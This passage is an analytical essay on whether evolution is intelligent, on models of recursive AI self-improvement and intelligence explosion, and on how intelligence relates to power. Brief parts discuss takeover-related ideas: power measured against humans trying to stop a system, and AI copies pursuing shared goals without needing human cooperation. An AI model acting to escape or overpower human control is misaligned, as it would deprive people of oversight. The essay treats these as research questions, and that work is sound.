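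These simulations are a good reply to the claim that evolution can only memorize. They show that a population can become better at meeting challenges it has never faced, without any foresight, as long as the new challenges resemble the old ones. But the researchers made sure of that resemblance, and we don't know how often it occurs in nature. The experiments also don't show that evolution learns efficiently, because a population still needs many generations to learn what a person might notice after seeing three pictures of insects.

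### Measuring the advantage over blind search

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define intelligence as efficiency of search, and measure it by comparison with blind search:

K = log<sub>10</sub>(τ<sub>blind</sub> / τ<sub>agent</sub>)

Here τ<sub>agent</sub> is the average amount of time, energy or any other resource that the system uses to reach the goal, and τ<sub>blind</sub> is the average amount used by a random walk with the same goal and the same possible moves. A system with a K of 0 does no better than chance, and each extra point means it is ten times more efficient. The thief who listens to one dial of the bicycle lock at a time needs about 22 tries on average, while a thief who ignores the clicks needs about 5,000, so K is about 2.4.

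Their simplest example is an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food ten cell lengths away. It arrives in about 100 seconds. If it wandered at random, it would need 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, which gives a K of about 2.2.

The other example is a flatworm in water containing barium chloride, which usually destroys the worm's head within three days. By day 37, the worm has a new head that tolerates the chemical, and the activity of about 2,700 of its gene transcripts has changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right ten of these to change. There are 5.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> possible sets of ten, and even if 100,000 stem cells each tried a new set every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 10<sup>20</sup> years. They conclude that K is about 21.

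Chis-Ciure and Levin describe this figure as conservative, but it seems very sensitive to their assumptions. If the worm had to find five genes instead of ten, K would be about 8.6. If a trillion of the possible sets worked instead of one, K would fall by 12. The calculation also counts a partly right set as a failure for the blind search. They say that K is only as reliable as the model of blind search behind it. The amoeba's score is more reliable because biologists have measured how fast amoebas wander.

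They apply K to organisms, but we can extend it to natural selection. Even if selection had to specify only 300 letters of DNA, blind search would need about 10<sup>180</sup> tries. If we count all 10<sup>44</sup> of Yudkowsky's experiments as evolution's tries, its K is still about 136, far above the worm's.

Evolution's high K score doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he compares evolution with engineers, while K measures it against guessing. Almost anything that uses feedback far outperforms guessing when the search space is large enough. K also grows with the difficulty of the task, so evolution's score of 136 on one task and an amoeba's 2.2 on another don't mean that evolution is more intelligent.

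### Intelligence as keeping order

Erden offers a different argument that evolution might be intelligent, based on the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how living things stay organized. To stay alive, an organism has to keep itself within a narrow range of states. According to the theory, this amounts to keeping a quantity called free energy low. Free energy is high when what the organism senses differs from what it expects based on its internal model of the world. The organism can lower it by revising the model or by seeking conditions that fit the model. Over longer periods, seeking observations that improve the model also helps.

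Erden considers these three activities a plausible definition of intelligence. All organisms together make up the living part of the Earth, and evolution governs how this part changes. If the living part as a whole also keeps down its free energy, the definition would cover evolution too. He calls this speculative and lets the reader decide.

The step from organisms to evolution looks weak. An organism may explore in order to learn, but mutations don't become more common just because they would provide useful information. A group also doesn't necessarily do what each of its members does. Even if the step works, the definition makes practically everything alive intelligent, as Erden more or less accepts, so it doesn't help much in judging how intelligent evolution is.

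He is more persuasive when he argues that brains and immune systems work somewhat like evolution. A growing brain produces far more connections than it needs and keeps the ones that work best. The immune system makes many slightly different cells and multiplies those that fit an invader. If variation and selection are part of how brains learn, we can't rule out that evolution is intelligent just because it relies on them too.

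### Does evolution have a goal?

Many people would say evolution can't be intelligent because it isn't trying to do anything. *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) describes intelligence as resolving uncertainty to reach a goal. Hochberg allows that physical systems can have a very basic form of intelligence, but says they can't make goals or choose between paths as living things can.

The usual reply is that attributing goals to evolution helps predict its results, as it does with a chess program. Sharks, dolphins and extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs descend from very different ancestors, but all have streamlined bodies with fins. Someone who knew that an animal's descendants would spend millions of years chasing fish in open water could have guessed this shape without knowing any of the mutations. Treating evolution as an optimizer is therefore useful by Yudkowsky's test of prediction.

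This reply works for definitions that need only an ordering. It fails for definitions that require something to represent the goal, because no part of a population represents "more offspring" and guides mutations toward it. Hochberg's own theory allows a partial answer. He divides intelligence into *solving*, which resolves the uncertainty immediately ahead, and *planning*, which breaks a goal into steps and compares possible routes, and he says solving alone is sometimes enough. Evolution doesn't plan, but it arguably does what Hochberg calls solving.

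### Does it have a model?

Someone planning a bridge can test it in a model first, but evolution has to build every design and let it live or die. One can argue in reply that the genome is a kind of model. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) describes evolution as a process in which organisms gain information about their environment. In its experiments with self-copying computer programs, selection acted strongly on how much of this information a program held, and only weakly on the program's length.

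*Cells as the first data scientists* goes further and says that one can understand a population of replicators as performing Bayesian inference. Selection and Bayesian updating use the same arithmetic. Suppose two variants are equally common and one leaves three times as many offspring. It will make up 75% of the next generation. Now suppose you think two hypotheses are equally likely, then see something that is three times as probable under one of them. You should now give that hypothesis a probability of 75%. In both cases, you multiply each old share by a measure of success, then rescale so that the shares add up to one.

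A population can thus store information about its past environments and update it correctly, but it can't use that information to work out what would happen if a new variant appeared. Most people who object that evolution has no model probably mean that it lacks this ability, and they are right. Whether intelligence requires the ability depends on the definition. Yudkowsky's doesn't require it, although a process without it will usually waste more trials.

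### Is there a single agent?

Evolution happens in many separate populations, and some of them evolve against each other. Whatever helps cheetahs tends to harm gazelles, and vice versa, so no single ordering of outcomes ranks both a faster cheetah and a faster gazelle as improvements.

Yudkowsky avoided part of this problem by speaking of optimization processes instead of optimizers. Brains and companies also consist of many parts, some of which compete. But the parts of a brain mostly serve one animal, while cheetahs and gazelles don't serve anything in common. So it makes more sense to ask how intelligent the evolution of a particular population is than how intelligent evolution is as a whole.

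This also affects estimates of evolution's efficiency. If the 10<sup>44</sup> experiments cover all of life, most of them took place in lineages, mainly of microbes, that contributed nothing to butterflies. Counting them all as part of the search that produced the butterfly makes evolution look more wasteful than the butterfly's own lineage was. But ignoring the failed lineages means counting only successes, which makes any search look efficient.

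### Who gets the credit?

The flatworm's ancestors had probably never been exposed to barium chloride in such amounts. No mutation and no selection between worms took place during those 37 days. The worm's cells found the solution, so it seems wrong to credit evolution with it.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes such cases as two nested processes. The outer process is slow and wasteful but is guided by real success and failure. It produces an inner process, such as a brain, that learns much faster but can be wrong about what matters. The essay compares the outer process to running a business when the only feedback is whether it went bankrupt, which provides one bit of information about millions of decisions. Once an organism exists, evolution "plays no role at 'runtime'", and the organism's own learning takes over.

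The same question arises with Deep Blue, whose programmers designed it but did not choose its moves. A fair way to divide the credit is by what each process found. Natural selection found a way to build worms whose cells can search for a solution when something disrupts them, and the cells found this particular solution. Counting the new head as a further achievement of evolution would credit the same search twice. Human inventions are an even clearer case, since natural selection produced human brains but did not design the steam engine.

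This takes little credit away from evolution. It still produced the bodies of butterflies, the chemistry of photosynthesis and the flatworm's ability to regenerate, which are the achievements that first made it look powerful. Animals may have contributed to some of these by choosing mates and food.

### The verdict under each definition

Evolution has a score under Legg and Hutter's formula only if we treat a population as the agent and reproduction as its reward. Such a population would eventually learn many simple tasks, but it would earn less reward than a quicker learner on tasks where delay is harmful.

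Kosoy's measure is the length of the shortest program that would do as well. Evolution gets few bits, however impressive its products are, because a very short program can copy with occasional errors and keep whatever reproduces. In the version that also counts time on a logarithmic scale, 10<sup>44</sup> trials add about 146 bits, plus something for the memory and for the work in each trial. These additions are small compared with the number of bits in a genome.

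| Definition of intelligence | Does evolution have it? | Assumption behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring well on IQ tests, or passing the Turing test | No | A system has to be able to take the test |
| Solving complex problems | Yes | A problem can exist without anyone posing it |
| Optimization power alone, as in MIRI's usage | Yes, a great deal | Designs rank by how well they reproduce in their own environment |
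| Lenat and Feigenbaum: quickly finding an adequate solution in an immense space | Yes | "Quickly" means compared with blind search |
| Kurzweil: making optimal use of limited resources | No | Organisms that die without offspring count as resources |
| Yudkowsky: efficient optimization across domains | Some, but much less than human engineers | Engineers would do better with the same time and experiments |
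| The whole function from resources to optimization power | Unclear | Nobody knows what engineers would achieve with 10<sup>44</sup> experiments |
| Optimization power with actions and observations held fixed | Possibly a lot | The population is internal to the process, so its size isn't penalized |
| Legg and Hutter: reward across many environments | Some | A population is an agent, and reproduction is its reward |
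| Success on a list of tasks per unit of energy | Very little | All the energy that the organisms used counts |
| Wang: adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources | Yes | A population is a single system that adapts |
| Kosoy: how rare a policy is, given its goal | Little | We rate the process and not the organisms it produced |
| Chollet: efficiency in turning knowledge and experience into skill | Little | Every life and death counts as experience |
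| Pfister and Jud: diverse goals in diverse worlds, efficiently and with little knowledge | Mixed | Range and lack of prior knowledge don't outweigh waste |
| Predicting accurately | No | Information in a genome isn't a forecast |
| Chen: predicting accurately and benefiting from it | No | Benefiting from past regularities isn't enough without forecasts |
| Chis-Ciure and Levin: efficiency compared with blind search | Yes, a great deal | Working genomes are extremely rare among random ones |
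| Hochberg: solving and planning | Solving only | An attributed goal is enough |
| Erden: keeping down free energy | Yes | The living world acts as one system |

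## Whether more optimization produces a more intelligent mind

Natural selection produced human brains, however little intelligence it has, so optimization can clearly make minds more intelligent. It is less clear how much effort each further gain takes. A mind that works on improving itself could improve faster and faster if gains stay about equally hard, but if they get harder quickly enough, even an enormous effort will eventually achieve little.

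### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the optimization effort that goes into improving it, divided by its recalcitrance. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes this as

dI/dt = O/R

where I is intelligence, t is time, O is effort and R is recalcitrance. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of improvement, and doubling the recalcitrance halves it. If a team of engineers works at a steady pace and recalcitrance never changes, intelligence rises by the same amount every year.

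Now suppose the system works on itself, with an effort proportional to its intelligence (O = aI, where a is a constant). The result depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises:

- If recalcitrance is a constant c, then dI/dt = (a/c)I, and intelligence grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest.
- If R = cI, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out. Then dI/dt = a/c, and intelligence grows linearly.
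- If R = cI<sup>2</sup>, then dI/dt = a/(cI), so growth slows down as intelligence rises. The square of intelligence grows linearly, which means that intelligence grows as the square root of time.

The table shows a system that starts with an intelligence of 1 and at first improves by 10% a year.

| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after t years | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
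| Constant | e<sup>0.1t</sup> | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| Proportional to intelligence | 1 + 0.1t | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Proportional to its square | √(1 + 0.2t) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

Benthall considers the constant and proportional cases, with some outside effort added, and argues that linear growth would not be an intelligence explosion. Growth could be faster than exponential if recalcitrance fell as intelligence rose. With R = c/I, the same system would reach infinite intelligence after ten years. A real system's intelligence can't become infinite, so some limit would have to stop this growth, but it could be extremely fast until then.

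Benthall also points out that Bostrom gives no units for any of these quantities. This is a serious problem because changing the scale changes the shape of the curve. Suppose we measure a mind's intelligence by how many random tries it would take to match its results, and this number grows exponentially from 1 to 22,026 over a century, as in the table's first row. If we measure the same mind in bits, its intelligence grows linearly from 0 to 14.4. A claim about "exponential growth in intelligence" therefore means little without a stated measure.

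### What human evolution shows

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky considered the objection that each equal improvement to a mind might take exponentially more rewriting than the one before. He replied that our ancestors were under roughly constant selection pressure, and each equal gain doesn't seem to have taken exponentially more time.

Yudkowsky expected an AI that could rewrite itself to improve much faster than our ancestors did. The organisms that natural selection produces rarely change how selection works, though sex is an exception. Similarly, scientists build on earlier discoveries, but with brains of the same basic design as those of the first farmers. An AI that could redesign its own way of thinking would not have this limitation, so each improvement could increase the effort available for the next one. A weak AI would fail at this, however, as a chimpanzee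 would if told to rewrite its own brain. Yudkowsky admitted that he was reasoning by analogy.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky compared the question to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first man-made self-sustaining chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut it down. Yudkowsky wanted to know the corresponding number for intelligence that goes back into improving intelligence.

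As an example of what a k below 1 might look like, he supposed that w units of work return only log<sub>2</sub> w. Then 1,000 units return 9.97. Reinvesting this return raises the total return to 9.98, and reinvesting again adds almost nothing. Blind search also has logarithmic returns.

Yudkowsky thought the history of human brains counted against such a low number. Fossils suggest that brain size grew at a steady or even slightly increasing rate over the last few million years. He also argued that if gains had become much harder, other species would have had time to catch up with us. For example, there are millions of poisonous species, and none has far better poison than all the rest.

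But selection for intelligence may have become stronger during this period, in which case steady growth could hide falling returns. Yudkowsky agreed that selection had probably strengthened somewhat, but argued that the evolution of human brains would have nearly stopped if the benefit of each improvement had collapsed, because less beneficial mutations are less likely to spread and take longer to do so. A mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and takes about 1,800 generations. With a 0.1% advantage, its chance is 0.2% and it takes about 18,000 generations, or about 370,000 years if a generation lasts 20 years.

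This is a good argument that better brains kept helping people reproduce, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that if everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny difference in ability can bring a large reproductive advantage. The same is true of any contest where a small lead wins everything. Brain size is also a resource rather than an achievement, so it does not measure intelligence under any of the definitions discussed so far.

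### Hanson's economy and Pope's lost learning

Hanson had objected in 2008 that Yudkowsky's account lacked a theoretical argument. In 2013, Yudkowsky described what he took to be Hanson's view, noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. On this view, k is slightly above 1. The world is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover, and its economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades. A single AI would contribute only a tiny part of progress in computer science, so its work on itself would matter much less than everyone else's work on AI. Growth would still speed up as machines took over more mental work, and Hanson has predicted an economy with a doubling time of between a month and a year.

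Yudkowsky also says that Hanson likes to ask why humans don't already have whatever advantage AI is supposed to have. For example, an AI might be expected to spend nearly all of its time on research, but humans have to spend most of theirs supporting themselves. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could support itself with a small part of its computing power, whereas a person needs a whole brain even for simple work. This seems plausible for an AI with few competitors. If many AI systems offered to do the same simple work, the price of that work would fall and each would have to do more of it. In any case, Hanson's evidence measures economic output, which depends on intelligence but also on land, machines and the number of people.

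Quintin Pope questions a different part of the evolutionary argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He estimates that a brain adjusts itself at least 1.2 billion times in 20 years, while selection adjusts the genome once per generation. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but human culture saves some of what people learn. Even if it saves only one part in 10,000, by his estimate culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

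Pope concludes that humans pulled ahead so quickly because they found a way around an extremely wasteful feature of evolution. The brain could have improved smoothly. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly if it contributed to AI research, but he doesn't think the human example is evidence for this.

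His argument is convincing against anyone who infers from farming and spaceflight that small changes to a brain bring huge gains in intelligence. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's fossil evidence, which concerns the brains themselves. Yudkowsky had also pointed out that advice such as "test ideas by experiment" is useless to a chimpanzee. Selection probably had to produce a brain that could sustain culture, and culture then produced most of the later achievements.

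The amount of intelligence that selection produced therefore depends partly on whether knowledge counts as intelligence. A person with a modern education succeeds at more tasks than the same person would have 50,000 years ago, and so is more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition. The extra knowledge doesn't count as intelligence by Chollet's definition.

### Armor instead of brains

Yudkowsky and Bagiński argue in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* that any agent powerful enough to affect whether humanity survives will be highly optimized. They give two reasons, either of which would be enough. The practical ways of building such an agent involve a great deal of optimization, and an agent that powerful would probably go on to optimize itself.

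They also describe an exception, in which someone runs a known algorithm on a huge amount of computing power and somehow prevents the result from modifying itself or creating other agents. Exhaustive search is an extreme example because it needs hardly any design work, but it counts as highly intelligent only under definitions that ignore computation. The claim is therefore safer if the definition of intelligence includes efficiency.

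Something can be highly optimized without being intelligent, because optimization produces intelligence only if it is aimed at intelligence or at something that requires it. Scorpions' ancestors have been under natural selection for as long as ours, because both lines go back to the first living things. But Yudkowsky notes that a contest between scorpions is more likely to depend on armor than one between humans is, so much of the selection on scorpions improved things other than their brains. Engineers can also spend years making a robot waterproof without making it more intelligent.

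### Diminishing returns

Even effort aimed at intelligence may bring less and less. Benthall argues that this must happen to an AI that tries to improve itself without outside help. He treats intelligence as the ability to predict, and considers four ways for an AI to predict better:

- It can calculate more accurately how evidence should change its beliefs, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
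- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better assumptions, but Benthall thinks an AI has no intelligent way to choose these without data.
- It can use better data, but has to get them from the outside world.

Recalcitrance therefore becomes infinite for the first three. For data, it depends on the AI's surroundings.

These limits exist, but they would slow an AI down only if it were already close to them. For example, the storm forecaster with time to test only a thousand of a million models could predict better with the same data and hardware by choosing the thousand more carefully. The rules of chess determine who would win any endgame under perfect play, but finding out takes a lot of computation. Benthall's argument is stronger where data arrive slowly. An AI studying aging may have to wait years for trial results, however well it reasons.

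*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues more broadly that there is too little support for the growth assumptions behind the idea that AI could quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of these assumptions is that recalcitrance falls. *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, explains that Bostrom based this assumption on the history of hardware and software, which he took to suggest that intelligence had been doubling every 18 months. If the effort behind that growth was roughly constant, recalcitrance must have been falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. If an AI then took over the work, and its effort was proportional to its intelligence, its intelligence would follow the curve that reaches infinity.

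Thorstad replies that the fast growth was in computing power, and that each doubling of it has added less and less to intelligence. On his account, recalcitrance has been rising for fifty years.

How strongly returns diminish again depends on the scale. Suppose a chess program gains 60 rating points each time its computing power doubles. On the rating scale, each further 60 points takes twice as much computing power as the last. But ratings are logarithmic, and a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten times as many game points as the opponent. Measured by this ratio, the program's strength doubles whenever its computing power quadruples. Returns diminish on both scales, as Thorstad says, but much less sharply when strength is measured by the ratio.

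Diminishing returns also don't rule out an explosion, because effort may grow faster than difficulty. Suppose recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is proportional to intelligence, which gave linear growth before. If effort now rises with the square of intelligence, growth is exponential again, and if it rises with the cube, intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. Effort might grow this fast if a more intelligent AI could also earn enough money to run many more copies of itself. Thorstad gives diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt and doesn't treat them as decisive on their own. He seems right that anyone who predicts an explosion needs evidence that effort will grow faster than difficulty, not just that it could.

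### AI systems that help to build AI

AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments, so researchers can begin to look for this evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI could keep speeding up its own progress even if outside inputs, such as researchers and computing power, stopped growing. In industries from farming to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, so steady growth has required ever more researchers. AI might avoid this need because the product can do some of the research.

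Their model follows a gain in *algorithmic efficiency*, say 1%, which lets an AI system reach the same capabilities with less training computation.

1. This adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.
2. If each point made research 15% more productive, 0.065 points would make it about 1% more productive.
3. In the past, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort should eventually bring about 1% more efficiency.

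At about 15% per point, each gain thus leads to another of the same size, and progress is exponential. Above this threshold, each gain leads to a larger one, and growth is faster than exponential. Below it, growth is slower than exponential but doesn't necessarily stop.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and the gains soon fade.

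The 9% may well be too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold increase had come during the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold.

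The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if the other figures stayed the same. If research effort has been growing faster than they assume, the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that research effort may be growing faster. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, but I wouldn't be surprised if better data reversed it.

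An acceleration could also be short or narrow. Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of computation, split equally between two kinds, and AI makes one kind a hundred times more efficient. The total falls to 50.5 units, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. AI might also improve mainly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as speeding up code. Such an AI could greatly accelerate its own development and still gain little intelligence by Yudkowsky's definition, which requires a wide range of domains.

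The Epoch index measures success on tests, so it fits Legg and Hutter's definition best, although people chose the tests. It doesn't record how much practice a model needed, which Chollet's definition would require. Algorithmic efficiency is closer to Yudkowsky's definition because it measures the resources used to reach a given result, but it counts only training computation.

### Fast progress is not enough

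Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold. He measures capability by how much the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard has fallen. This is a measure of efficiency, and he says that it isn't a universal measure of intelligence. His threshold depends on the number

R<sub>AI</sub> = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of this benefit that survives testing, review and other delays in the development process, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. Improvements amplify themselves if aχ/σ is above 1. For example, if a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, the ratio is 0.75 and each gain fades. If the company gets better at checking and using what its AI produces, and χ rises to 0.8, the ratio becomes 1.2 even though the AI is no more capable.

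In this model, one can't tell from the speed of progress whether AI is amplifying its own improvement. A company whose number is below 1 may still advance quickly by buying more computers, while a company just above 1 may at first seem to make ordinary progress. Development time also limits the speed. If the number is 1.5 and each new AI model takes six months to develop, a gain can grow by at most half every six months, however much research the company does. Improvement may also stop amplifying itself as the remaining discoveries get harder.

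Companies can cross the threshold together even if none would alone. Suppose a gain at either of two companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and one 0.5 times as large at the other. Each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they reach 1.2. Burtsev's numbers are illustrations, not estimates, so they don't show which side of the threshold real companies are on.

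*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a stricter test. It defines a system's *grasp* as the performance the system can reach with each possible amount of work, given a fixed amount of information about the task. This is close to defining intelligence as a whole function from resources to results.

Sunehag counts an AI as recursively improving only if each system helps build a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work. Suppose a system with a score of 50 needs 1,000 hours of computation to produce one that scores 55. The new system then has to produce a comparable improvement on itself, perhaps to 60, in less than 1,000 hours. Building another 55-point system in 500 hours wouldn't be enough. Deciding which improvements are comparable raises the problem of scale again, since the step from 55 to 60 may be much harder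 than the step from 50 to 55.

Sunehag also separates human work from machine work. If AI takes over most of the coding, new models may appear sooner because researchers have less to do, even though the total computation behind each improvement has gone up. Running many AI systems in parallel can also produce results sooner while using more computation in total. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that on one benchmark, four agents working together used about twice as much text in total as a single agent to reach the same score, and sixteen agents used about four times as much, though the larger groups may have finished sooner.

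## Whether more intelligence gives more control over events

A mind that becomes more intelligent doesn't automatically gain control over events, because control also depends on money, authority and what other people are willing to do. In a 2008 comment under *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson wrote that wealth and power also let people achieve goals that were unlikely beforehand. If a billionaire pays for a tower in the desert, the tower is just as improbable as if the billionaire had designed it and laid every brick. We therefore can't tell from the number of bits whether the owner is clever or only rich.

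Another reader answered that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence. For example, you can buy an iPhone from the clever engineers who designed it. This explains where the intelligence behind the phone came from, but buying the phone doesn't make you intelligent. Money also buys land and raw materials, which nobody's intelligence produced.

### The king and the peasant

Armstrong accepted this consequence in 2012 because he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is, not how powerful it could be in other circumstances. He remarked that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, and that a naive search program running across the whole internet has more than a much better program running on Colossus, a British code-breaking computer from the Second World War.

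Suppose the king and the peasant both want a bridge at the best of 1,024 possible sites. If neither acts, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that somebody will build a bridge, and its site would be random. The king orders a bridge but picks the site at random, so he averages about 11.4 bits, 10 for getting a bridge and 1.4 for the site. The peasant knows the best site but can't pay for a bridge, so gets 0 bits. With the king's treasury, the peasant would get 20 bits.

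Knowing the best site therefore adds 8.6 bits for someone with a treasury and nothing for someone without one. Yudkowsky's definition handles this case well because it compares systems with the same resources. Authority over other people is a resource, so by this definition the peasant is more intelligent even though the king has more control.

### Heads of state

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person alive and Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. A narrower definition is skill at handling abstract concepts and mentally rotating shapes. But the most powerful people don't have the most of this skill, and Patel suggests, without giving figures, that extreme power might be even less correlated with it than with height.

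He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy give a misleading picture of power because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, people mostly get power by having the authority and trust to make others collaborate with them. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority.

Someone who holds authority constant can accept all of this. To compare Trump's intelligence with another person's, we would ask what each would achieve in the same office. A reader on Patel's site similarly asked whether Trump would achieve his goals more effectively with ten more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Extreme power also takes charisma, a desire for power and a tolerance for risk, so the most powerful people need not be the most intelligent, even if intelligence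 helps a lot.

Suppose power and intelligence both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, which would be high for a single trait. The most powerful of a million people would then, on average, have an IQ of about 136, or 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Roughly 7,500 of the million would have a higher IQ.

Holding authority constant is harder when people have acquired it themselves. Stalin was a shoemaker's son, and giving everyone the authority he had at the end of his career ignores whatever skill got him there. If we only equalize what people start with, he again ranks near the top in control over events. Ruling a country of 150 million people counts as about 27 bits of optimization if the baseline is picking the ruler at random from its citizens.

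A better reply is that somebody was going to rule the country, and whoever did would have scored 27 bits even if they got there by luck, like a lottery winner. We can't tell skill from luck by looking at one career. We would also need to know how often Stalin would have risen to power in slightly different circumstances, and how well he would have done at tasks unrelated to politics.

Authority is also easier to lose than intelligence. Armstrong considered measuring "opposed" optimization power, which is what a system can achieve when humans want to stop it. A king whose subjects refuse to obey has very little opposed optimization power.

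### Specialists and groups

Patel's argument partly depends on whether social skill counts as intelligence. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Armstrong imagines three separate abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. A system's power is the product of the three scores. He supposes that these three systems would be equally hard to build:

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
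|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist is the most powerful, although the first system is the most evenly capable. The numbers are invented, but they show that power can rise while the range of abilities narrows. Yudkowsky's definition requires a wide range of domains, so it is unclear whether the more powerful system also counts as more intelligent. A commenter compared the specialist to a ruler who is very good at manipulating people and taking over societies but stupid about what to do afterward.

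Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who wrote that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while national IQ is strongly correlated with national outcomes. Patel thinks this is because intelligent people also benefit those around them, for example by saving and cooperating more. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire.

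The national figures are weaker evidence than they look, because richer countries can also afford the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores. The example of Trevithick is more useful, because his engine had an enormous effect on the world but he got little of what most people want from their work.

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and doesn't expect one AI to outthink everybody. A reader of Patel's crosspost on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that human power depends on bringing together people with different abilities, but that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and thousands of copies could then pursue the same goals. The reader added that Trump doesn't know what his authority could achieve if he combined it with physics and technology. The reader accepts most of what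 Patel says about human power and disputes only whether AI systems would need human cooperation as much as people do. Evidence about today's politicians can't settle that question.

### Intelligence and success among people

To measure how well intelligence tests predict success, the sociologist Tarmo Strenze in 2007 combined studies that tested people and later recorded their careers. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) reprints the results next to other researchers' figures for several more kinds of success. The last column below converts each correlation into how often the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people does better, assuming that both measures follow bell curves.

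| Kind of success | Correlation with intelligence | Studies | People | More intelligent person does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 59 | 84,828 | 69% |
| Occupation | 0.43 | 45 | 72,290 | 64% |
| Becoming a group's leader | 0.25 | 65 | not given | 58% |
| Income | 0.20 | 31 | 58,758 | 56% |
| Negotiation | 0.07 | 5 | 862 | 52% |
| Happiness | 0.05 | 19 | 2,546 | 52% |

Two earlier meta-analyses found correlations of 0.15 and 0.27 between intelligence and income. Even the higher one leaves more than 90% of the differences in income unexplained. But income is hard to predict from other factors too. Its correlation with parents' income is also 0.20, and its correlation with the person's own education is only 0.29.

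These figures don't control for resources, and intelligent children tend to have better-off parents. Strenze reviews studies that correct for this and reports that intelligence usually still predicts success among people whose parents had similar education, jobs and incomes. Family background also matters among people of similar intelligence. These results are roughly what we would expect from Yudkowsky's definition, but they don't test it directly, because not everyone wants money or a high-status job. The low figure for happiness might mean that intelligent people get hardly more of what they want than others do, or that they want more.

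Wealth may depend on intelligence even less than income does. Zagorsky (2007), in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, used a survey that followed young Americans for decades. With other factors held constant, each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income per year, but there was no statistically significant relationship between IQ and wealth. Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a textbook figure based on Zagorsky's 7,403 participants, gives a correlation of 0.30 between intelligence and income. If more intelligent people earn more but don't end up richer, then greater intelligence doesn't necessarily lead people to accumulate more resources to use.

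### Do the highest earners stand out?

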